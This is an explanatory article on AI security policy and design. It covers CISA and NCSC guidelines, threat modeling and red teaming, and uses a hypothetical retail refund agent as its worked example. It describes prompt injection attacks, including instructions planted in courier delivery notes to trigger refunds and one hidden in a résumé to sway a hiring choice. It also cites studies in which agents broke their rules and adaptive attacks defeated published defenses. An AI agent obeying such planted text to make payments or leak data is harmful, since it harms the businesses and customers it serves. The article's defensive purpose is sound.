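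Kelley has not clearly said whether secure by design should be compulsory. People who oppose regulation sometimes make remarks like hers about innovation, but one sentence in a press release isn't enough to show that she opposes it. A year earlier, she had told companies to prepare for new rules and did not object to the rules herself.

### Does voluntary guidance change anything?

Hughes thought the guidelines would have much less effect than a law. In Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules*, he said the word "should" appeared in them "I think 51 times". The published text uses it about 14 times. Most of its advice is written as statements, such as "You document the creation, operation, and life cycle management" of models, which sound firmer but are no more binding. His argument, which doesn't depend on the count, is that security costs money and slows things down, and that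 when companies are racing to market, "people tend to not do what they're not required to do".

Other critics thought the guidelines contained too little that was new or specific. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at AppOmni, told TechFinitive that they were "still pretty vague" about practical steps (*NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*). SiliconANGLE (2023) called them a "curious collection of common sense suggestions". But CISA's position was that AI developers had been neglecting well-known precautions, and if so, it was right to repeat them.

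Hughes also gave an argument for the lighter approach, saying that compliance can be bureaucratic and can shut out younger companies that can't afford it. Guidance is also easier to revise. In the NCSC blog post *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W said the two agencies would review the text regularly, which is useful because attacks change quickly. Even voluntary guidance can acquire some legal weight. Many American laws require companies to have "reasonable" security without defining it, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) advised developers to measure their practices against the guidelines. A company that ignored them might find it harder to persuade a court that its precautions were reasonable.

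There is some evidence that signing the pledge led to action. Six months after the launch, signers told The Record that they had made significant improvements, such as requiring multi-factor authentication for more users and moving customers off old products that no longer received automatic updates. These are the companies' own accounts, and nobody compared the signers with similar companies that hadn't signed. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to an announcement that Snowflake, which stores data for other businesses, would block password-only logins by November 2025. That change is substantial, but Snowflake had a strong reason to make it even without the pledge, because criminals had used stolen passwords to raid many of its customers' accounts in 2024.

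Hughes seems to be right about incentives. A voluntary commitment can speed up a change that a company already has reason to make, but it is much less likely to get a company to delay a profitable AI product over a flaw its customers can't see.

### Where policy stands in late 2026

CISA's program has lost momentum. The agency has archived its roadmap for AI (CISA, 2023), which it published in the same month as the guidelines, and its announcement of the pledge's first signers. But if the figure of 367 is correct, companies have kept joining the pledge. Bright Defense suggested that buyers use the list of signers to ask companies what they have changed, but warned that being on the list doesn't prove a company's products are secure.

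Later guidance has paid more attention to customers. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a joint publication from the US National Security Agency and its partners, is for organizations that run AI systems someone else developed. Most of Kelley's audience is in that position and still has to decide what the system may connect to and who may use it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, also asked for advice on securing AI agents, and the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarized the replies. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a catalog of AI vulnerabilities resembling CVE, which suggests that the need CISA identified in August 2023 still exists. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that the government's definitions of a security incident don't fit cases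 where an agent with permission to act causes harm. This is a practical problem for any scheme like the playbook, because companies have to agree on what an incident is before they can report one.

Binding rules have advanced further in Europe. When the pledge began, ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* contrasted it with a European law on the security of digital products, which companies could be prosecuted for breaking, and a British law against default passwords in smart devices. The EU's AI Act goes further than both laws on flaws specific to AI, requiring providers of "high-risk" systems to guard, where appropriate, against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. The bank's fraud detector would probably be exempt, because the Act's list of high-risk uses excludes detecting financial fraud. The EU has postponed the duties for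 high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

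## How do threat modeling and red teaming shape an AI system's design?

The 2023 guidelines place threat modeling at the design stage and red teaming before release, and Kelley recommends both. Threat modeling gives a team its first chance to change a design, because the team can do it before building anything. Red teamers need something to attack, so they test how well the team's design choices work.

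### Four questions about a refund agent

Security consultant and author Adam Shostack created the standard framework for threat modeling, which he discussed in *The Four Question Framework with Adam Shostack* on The Threat Modeling Podcast. It consists of four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? In *A New Hope for Threat Modeling* on The CyberTuesday Podcast, he recommends starting with these questions because people often try to model everything at once and get overwhelmed.

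Suppose the retailer with the customer-service assistant now wants it to issue refunds, which would make it an AI agent. To answer the first question, the team draws a diagram of how a refund would work. A customer types a message, and the agent looks up the order and the courier's delivery notes and sends the refund amount to a payment service. The team marks every point where text arrives from somebody the retailer doesn't control. The customer's message is an obvious one, but the team could easily miss the delivery notes.

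For the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. It covers pretending to be someone else, tampering with data, denying one's actions, leaking information, disabling a service and gaining powers one shouldn't have. In the retailer's case, a stranger might claim a customer's refund, or someone might plant an instruction to pay in a delivery note. The retailer's staff might also write the agent's instructions badly.

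The team changes the design when it answers the third question. It can remove or limit a risky feature, add a check, or accept the risk. For example, it might stop the agent from reading delivery notes and have the payment service refuse any automatic refund above a fixed amount. On SE Radio's *Matthew Adams on AI Threat Modeling and STRIDE GPT* (2024), Adams used smart meters to explain why it is cheaper to do this early. An engineer can correct a meter's design in an afternoon, but fixing a flaw in installed meters may require a visit to every house.

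The team uses the last question to check its work. Shostack has also worded it as "Did we do a good job?", but Hardy and Young's *Threat Modeling (with Adam Shostack)* gives a version with the word "enough". That wording is more useful because nobody can list every threat, so a team has to stop somewhere.

Kelley has said little in public about how to do threat modeling. In August 2023, she talked with Shostack, who specializes in it, at the Black Hat security conference for The MLSecOps Podcast's *Exploring AI/ML Security Risks* (2023). According to Shostack + Friends' *ML Sec Ops*, they discussed the overall state of AI security, the largest threat and what most needed attention. Those topics don't include threat modeling itself. In her January 2024 column for SC Media, Kelley recommended modeling threats early.

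In May 2024, Kelley told Silicon Republic that she was excited about AI-assisted threat modeling. Many organizations "don't know where to start", she said, and an assistant could start the process for them. Adams's STRIDE GPT is one such tool. The user describes an application, and a language model suggests threats under the six STRIDE headings and possible protections against them.

This probably helps a team that doesn't know where to start. But the model works from the description it receives, so if the retailer forgets to mention the delivery notes, the tool is unlikely to warn about them. A long list of generic threats could also bring back the problem Shostack describes. The team still has to decide which threats matter and what losses it can accept.

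### What red teamers find, and where it goes

A red team first agrees on a goal and limits with the system's owner. For the refund agent, the goal might be to get a refund for an order that never existed, and one limit might be to attack only a test copy that can't make real payments. The testers then try many approaches and record what they sent, which version of the agent received it and what the agent did, so that the developers can reproduce each successful attack.

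Testers should attack more than the model. In *AI Red Teaming*, CISA's Spring and Bawa treat the practice as one part of the wider testing that software already needs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialized form of cybersecurity red teaming and should also cover a system's non-AI components. ForcedLeak supports this view, because a team testing only the model would never have found the expired web address that let the data out.

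Whether red teaming improves the design depends on what the developers do with the findings. Suppose the testers trick the agent into issuing a refund by planting an instruction in a delivery note. The developers could patch the problem by blocking that wording, but the testers would soon find another. Or they could stop the agent from reading delivery notes, which closes that route altogether. They should also record that change in the threat model, so that nobody later restores the agent's access to the notes.

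Findings can also help teams that haven't built anything yet. Adrian Wood, a red teamer at Dropbox, maintains a public catalog of attacks on machine-learning systems. In The MLSecOps Podcast's *Season 2 Finale*, he described teams using it for threat modeling. They might ask whether they can use a certain place to store "embeddings", the lists of numbers that AI systems use to represent text. Researchers have shown how to turn embeddings back into something close to the original text, but people tend to say yes because the numbers look meaningless. A team that learns about this attack from the catalog can protect its embeddings as carefully as the original documents.

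In the same episode, Oleksandr Yaremchuk, who worked on a security tool for language models, described a small experiment in which he and his colleagues gave a model three résumés and hid an instruction in the one from the least experienced candidate. The model chose that candidate. One trial doesn't show how often this would happen, but it is enough reason for a designer to treat résumés as untrusted input.

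Kelley wants adversarial testing to begin before release and continue afterward. In TechNewsWorld, she told developers to plan for attacks on models during development and to stress-test regularly to find weaknesses before attackers do. In her guide for Help Net Security, she calls for "extensive testing and security validation" at the release stage. She told Alger in September 2025 that red-team testing of agents in pilot deployments can "help uncover weaknesses early".

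In that last remark, "early" means before full release. By the time of a pilot, the retailer has already chosen a model and connected it to the payment service. Red teamers can start somewhat sooner by attacking a prototype or testing several models before the retailer picks one. But a pilot is a bad time to learn that the agent should never have had access to payments, so the retailer has to settle that question first, through threat modeling.

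Protect AI, Kelley's employer at the time of the first two articles, had a stake in this advice. It bought SydeLabs, which red-teamed language models, in July 2024 and sold an automated red-teaming product called Recon. The company's fuller article on the subject, from March 2025, is credited to Ruchir Patwa on its blog, so it is not evidence of Kelley's views.

### The refund agent in numbers

The refund example comes from a warning by Kelley. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, quoted it when he announced one of her talks. She compared a malformed prompt to a misplaced comma in a contract and said one simple error could cost thousands in "unnecessary refunds". She was describing a mistake, but an agent that can issue refunds by mistake could also be tricked into issuing them.

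The figures below are invented. The agent handles 2,000 requests a day, of which 0.5%, or ten, are manipulative. One in five of those succeeds, and each success costs $400, so the retailer loses $800 a day. The retailer considers two defenses: a filter that halves the attackers' success rate, and a rule in the payment service that limits any automatic refund to $50.

| Design | Successful attacks per day | Cost of each | Daily loss |
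|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2 | $400 | $800 |
| Filter | 1 | $400 | $400 |
| $50 limit | 2 | $50 | $100 |
| Filter and limit | 1 | $50 | $50 |

To match the limit on its own, the filter would have to stop seven of every eight attacks that now succeed. It is also less effective against people who keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working with the filter in place and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 89% without the filter.

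The limit's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the attackers' success rate. Even if every manipulative request worked, the retailer would lose $500 a day instead of $4,000. The limit also covers the case Kelley described. If a badly written instruction caused 20 needless refunds of $400, the retailer would lose $8,000 without the limit and $1,000 with it. A manipulation filter would probably miss this error because nobody was manipulating the agent.

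A limit also adds labor costs, because a person must now approve larger refunds. If 100 honest requests a day exceed $50 and each takes five minutes to review, that is more than eight hours of work, or about $210 at $25 an hour. This retailer would still save money overall. A shop that sells mostly furniture might have to send nearly every request to a person, and would then have little use for the agent. The designers must also apply the limit to each order and customer over time, or people will ask for $50 repeatedly.

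### What a passed test leaves open

Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts on the finished agent and every one fails. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an agent that receives ten manipulative requests a day would comply with one about every ten days. This estimate assumes that real attackers resemble the testers, but attackers have good reason to try something the testers didn't.

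Large trials have found that attackers are likely to succeed if they keep trying. Palo Alto Networks' *Red Teaming Your AI Before Attackers Do* refers to more than 60,000 successful attacks and says most models failed within a hundred queries. The company sells red teaming, but its figures match those that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2025 from a public competition. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, for instance by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. About one attempt in 30 succeeded. At that rate, someone making a hundred attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

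Defenses can also look stronger in their developers' tests than they are. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported on 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of them, the developers had measured attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The original tests had mainly used attackers who didn't know about the defense or didn't adjust to it.

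Both studies tested systems from 2025, and newer models may well resist those attacks. But the retailer can't assume that its own agent will keep improving, because a test result applies only to the version tested. The AI company may update the rented model, or the retailer may rewrite the instructions or let the agent change delivery addresses as well. In her guide for Help Net Security, Kelley therefore calls for monitoring after release. The retailer should also save every attack that has worked and rerun them all after each change. This will catch old weaknesses that return, but the retailer will need new tests to find new ones.

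### Designing for an attack without a complete fix

In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Developers can make attacks harder by training a language model to prioritize their instructions or by marking outside text as data. But in both cases they are trying to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model doesn't inherently make.

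David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has authority and uses it on behalf of someone who has none. If an attacker can confuse the refund agent, they could at worst do whatever direct access to the payment service would allow. The designers should therefore limit the agent's actions with ordinary software that doesn't rely on a language model, as the $50 rule does.

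He also passes on a principle from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A courier has no right to approve refunds, so an agent that has just read a courier's note shouldn't have that right either. Customers can't normally approve their own refunds, but a $50 limit in effect lets every customer do so up to that amount. Once the limit is described this way, the retailer's managers can decide whether they are comfortable with it.

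Filters play a smaller role in this approach. In Help Net Security's *Is Agentic AI too smart for your own good?*, Yonatan Striem-Amit of the security company 7AI recommended filtering inputs by length and content, giving each agent minimal access, and managing permissions outside the model. David C agrees about permissions but is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and says a language model may be the wrong tool if a business can't tolerate the remaining risk.

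David C points to a more ambitious design called CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. On a standard set of tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

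That is a modest drawback for a real guarantee, but the guarantee covers less than the retailer needs. CaMeL would stop a courier's note from adding a payment to the plan. The retailer would still need the payment limit, because a customer could lie about a broken lamp and CaMeL would allow the refund request as a legitimate one from the user.

### Kelley's advice on agents

Kelley has recently given similar advice. According to the description of her 2026 talk *Agentic AI: From Risk Awareness to Practical Control*, companies shouldn't give an agent credentials, payment data or access to live systems that they wouldn't give an intern, unless they understand the risk. The comparison is a good guide to permissions, though it may understate the possible damage. An intern who falls for a trick might approve one bad refund before somebody notices, but the retailer's agent handles 2,000 requests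 a day and could approve many.

Kelley told Help Net Security in February 2025 that defenders must account for agents that can chain several low-risk steps into a dangerous sequence. She was talking about attackers' agents, but the point applies equally to a company's own. Looking up an order, changing an address and issuing a small refund are each routine, but together they might be theft. She called for comprehensive logs and for software that connects events over long periods. David C adds that failed attempts to use a tool deserve attention, because an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed.

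She told Alger that companies need "strong human-in-the-loop controls" and clear accountability, so that people can check and stop what an agent does. In the same interview, she praised agents for their speed and for scaling up work that once needed manual intervention. A company can't fully have both, because an agent saves little time if a person must approve everything it does. A reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless requests may also start approving them without reading. Threat modeling can help a company choose which actions need approval, because it identifies the few that could do serious harm.

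This is consistent with what Kelley said before. On CyberArk's *Securing Data Amid the AI Gold Rush* (2023), she was already discussing least privilege, the principle of giving each person or program only the access it needs. At Protect AI she wrote mostly about what goes into a model, such as its training data and files, but at Noma she talks more about what an agent can do. According to a summary of GovInfoSecurity's *Securing Agentic AI*, a 2026 interview, she blames many failures on companies that deploy agents without proper guardrails, monitoring and governance. Unintended data exposure often involves no malice, according to the same summary, which fits her warning about refunds.

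Noma again sells something close to what she recommends. Seals (2026) reported in *Noma Launches Agentic Access Control to Govern AI Agents and MCP Servers* that the company launched a product in June 2026 that controls which tools and data agents can reach. A large company with hundreds of agents may need such a product to keep track of them, but the retailer with one agent can set a refund limit in its existing payment software.

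Many companies have yet to get AI agents' permissions under control. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, September 2026) describes security chiefs struggling to keep over-privileged agents from causing unintended harm. Leaving access out of an agent's original design is much easier than removing it later, when people already rely on the agent and must be told it will do less.
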